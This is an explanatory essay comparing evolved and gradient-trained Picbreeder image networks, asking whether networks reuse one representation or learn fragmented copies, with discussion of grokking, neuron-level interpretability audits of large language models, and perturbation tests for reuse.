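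A repeated pattern in a network's output doesn't show whether the network implements the pattern once and reuses it or has learned it several times over. Induction heads reuse one rule to copy earlier tokens, whatever those tokens are. A convolutional image generator also reuses the same filters at every position, so the extra objects in an oversized picture all come from the same weights. But the butterfly's matching wings came from one shared structure in the evolved network and from two separate structures in the trained network.

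### Is the comparison fair?

The trained network might have a tidy representation that maps of single neurons miss, because a feature may correspond to a combination of neurons. Kumar and colleagues redrew the maps along the directions in which each layer's activity varied most, but this made the maps for the trained skull only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights together in random directions, a test that does not favor individual neurons. The trained network's pictures still broke up, while the evolved network's changed in meaningful ways. Many other combinations remain untested, but these results make a hidden tidy representation less likely.

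The networks' activation functions are unusual too. Most modern networks use simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Picbreeder's networks could also use a bell curve, which gives the same value at x and −x, and a sine wave, which repeats. One neuron can produce symmetry and another a row of identical stripes. Both skull networks had the same functions, so the functions alone can't explain the difference between them. Networks trained with only ReLU were also disorganized. However, the researchers had no evolved ReLU network to compare, and evolution might not find such organized solutions without functions that supply symmetry.

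The wiring may matter more. The distance d is the same on the left and right, so any neuron that receives only y and d is symmetrical. Evolution can produce such a neuron by never adding a connection from x, while a densely connected network starts with a random weight on that connection and has to learn to cancel it. However, when Kumar and colleagues trained the original sparse network with gradient descent, it failed to draw the skull in all three attempts.

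In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring within the layered version and trained the remaining weights from scratch. Gradient descent then produced partly organized networks with many symmetrical maps. They got a similar result when they started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The number of layers also had to suit the picture.

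To score these networks, Do and colleagues changed each weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. In their best pruned networks, 18% of weights passed on the skull, 28% on the butterfly and 24% on the apple. Three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights. The highest scores were 63%, 86% and 57%, apparently from the original Picbreeder networks. Wiring therefore seems to explain only part of the gap. The score is rough because a weight with no visible effect also passes.

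Human selection is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that Picbreeder favors networks whose perturbations lead to varied pictures that people find compelling. A weight sweep closely resembles the mutations that visitors chose from. The evolved skull comes from a long line of networks that people selected partly for how well they responded to such changes, which nothing in gradient descent favored. The sweeps reveal a real difference between the finished networks, but they don't show that gradient descent caused it.

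Other evidence suggests that gradient descent is not the only cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular pictures, without people choosing among the results. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models choose the pictures, and repeats the sweeps on a cruder skull produced by that version. It also warns that evolution builds a network's structure as it goes, while gradient descent works on a fixed one.

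### The same butterfly with and without a penalty

A cleaner comparison would train both networks by gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, did this with the butterfly. They trained two networks with the same layers for 50,000 steps each, but gave one an additional penalty:

total loss = picture error + λ × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error comes from a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each neuron's map and then rebuilds it. In one version, it compresses the map's 65,536 values into just two numbers. Simple, regular maps are easier to rebuild, so the penalty pushes the first network towards them. The weight of the penalty, λ, starts at zero so that the first network can begin to learn the picture.

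Both networks drew nearly identical butterflies, but the maps in the network with the penalty followed the butterfly's structure more closely. Two networks can therefore differ internally even when they share an architecture, a target and a basic training method. Since the penalty directly rewards regular maps, this experiment does not show that regular maps are useful.

A second experiment gives better evidence of that. Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. An ordinary transformer answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but it got almost none of the unseen problems right for tens of thousands more and mastered them only after about 79,000. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Adding the autoencoder penalty to the usual penalty on large weights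 cut the median number of steps needed to master the unseen problems by a factor of about 12.

In the ordinary transformer, the regular patterns that accompanied correct answers to unseen problems were faintly visible in its internal activity long before its performance on those problems improved. Its answers to the training problems were correct almost from the start, so they didn't reflect this change.

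### A conjecture about large models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may contain the same kind of disorder. A language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time, although calculus depends on arithmetic. It might therefore develop one makeshift version of arithmetic for calculus problems and another for shopping lists. With enough examples, both could give correct answers without ever merging. Problems would appear mainly where examples are scarce, such as at the frontier of research, or when the model has to learn something new.

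The researchers call their paper a position paper and present this claim as a conjecture. They did not sweep the weights of any large model. Each picture network also learns from only one picture, so little in its training favors a general representation of skulls. They accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to encode symmetry once, but they think it might instead produce only more fragments that fit the data better.

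Most of their examples from large models are outputs. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it counted 10 animals among 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got both right. In spring 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. The researchers take such cases as signs that a model has separate procedures for what should be one skill.

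However, different outputs can also come from a shared representation. GPT-3 may have had a single addition procedure but passed numbers to it less reliably when they referred to animals. A better test would be to switch off the components it needs for the pencil problem and check whether this affects its answers to the chicken problem. Studies of internal activity provide more relevant evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained on the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules about particular squares, and that Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they cover only a few skills.

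### How tidy are the neurons of large models?

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a late 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that large language models are more orderly inside than many researchers had assumed. It considers each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Some functions that seemed unrelated had a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

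Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looks at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" whether the prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

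These results are evidence against severe entanglement, at least at the level of single neurons, but they are much weaker evidence about fracture. A network could cleanly represent the left wing with one neuron and the right wing with another, and both would score perfectly in an audit of single neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models retrieve facts through several paths. The neurons involved generally represent related concepts, so each path may contribute something different, but some could be redundant copies. Sheppard and colleagues similarly object that this line of research mostly describes representations without evaluating them.

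The number of neurons involved also makes fracture hard to rule out. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if a short description fits each of these neurons, someone still has to work out which of them do the same job.

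### Testing for reuse

Testing a network on more prompts may not show whether it reuses a representation. Thomas (2025) points out in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that different internal mechanisms can agree on everything observable, even when an experimenter deliberately changes the observable conditions. The two skull networks come close to this, because their outputs match over the whole grid. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure their internal activity or perturb something inside them.

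The same difficulty arises when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a large model. A model that no longer answers questions about hacking may have lost the information or only stopped using it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Perturbations can also reveal differences between pictures of similar quality. Steering changed Stable Diffusion's new pictures gradually but its memorized ones abruptly.

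Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A researcher who finds a "symmetry neuron" should therefore check how often the same method finds one in an untrained network.

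For a repeated pattern, the most direct test is to perturb the part of the network that produces one copy and see whether the others change with it. If they do, the copies share at least part of their representation. If only one changes, they may still share an earlier stage. In the evolved skull, changing one weight makes a single eye wink, even though the same structure underlies both sides. A sweep of that weight alone would wrongly suggest that the network had learned each eye separately.
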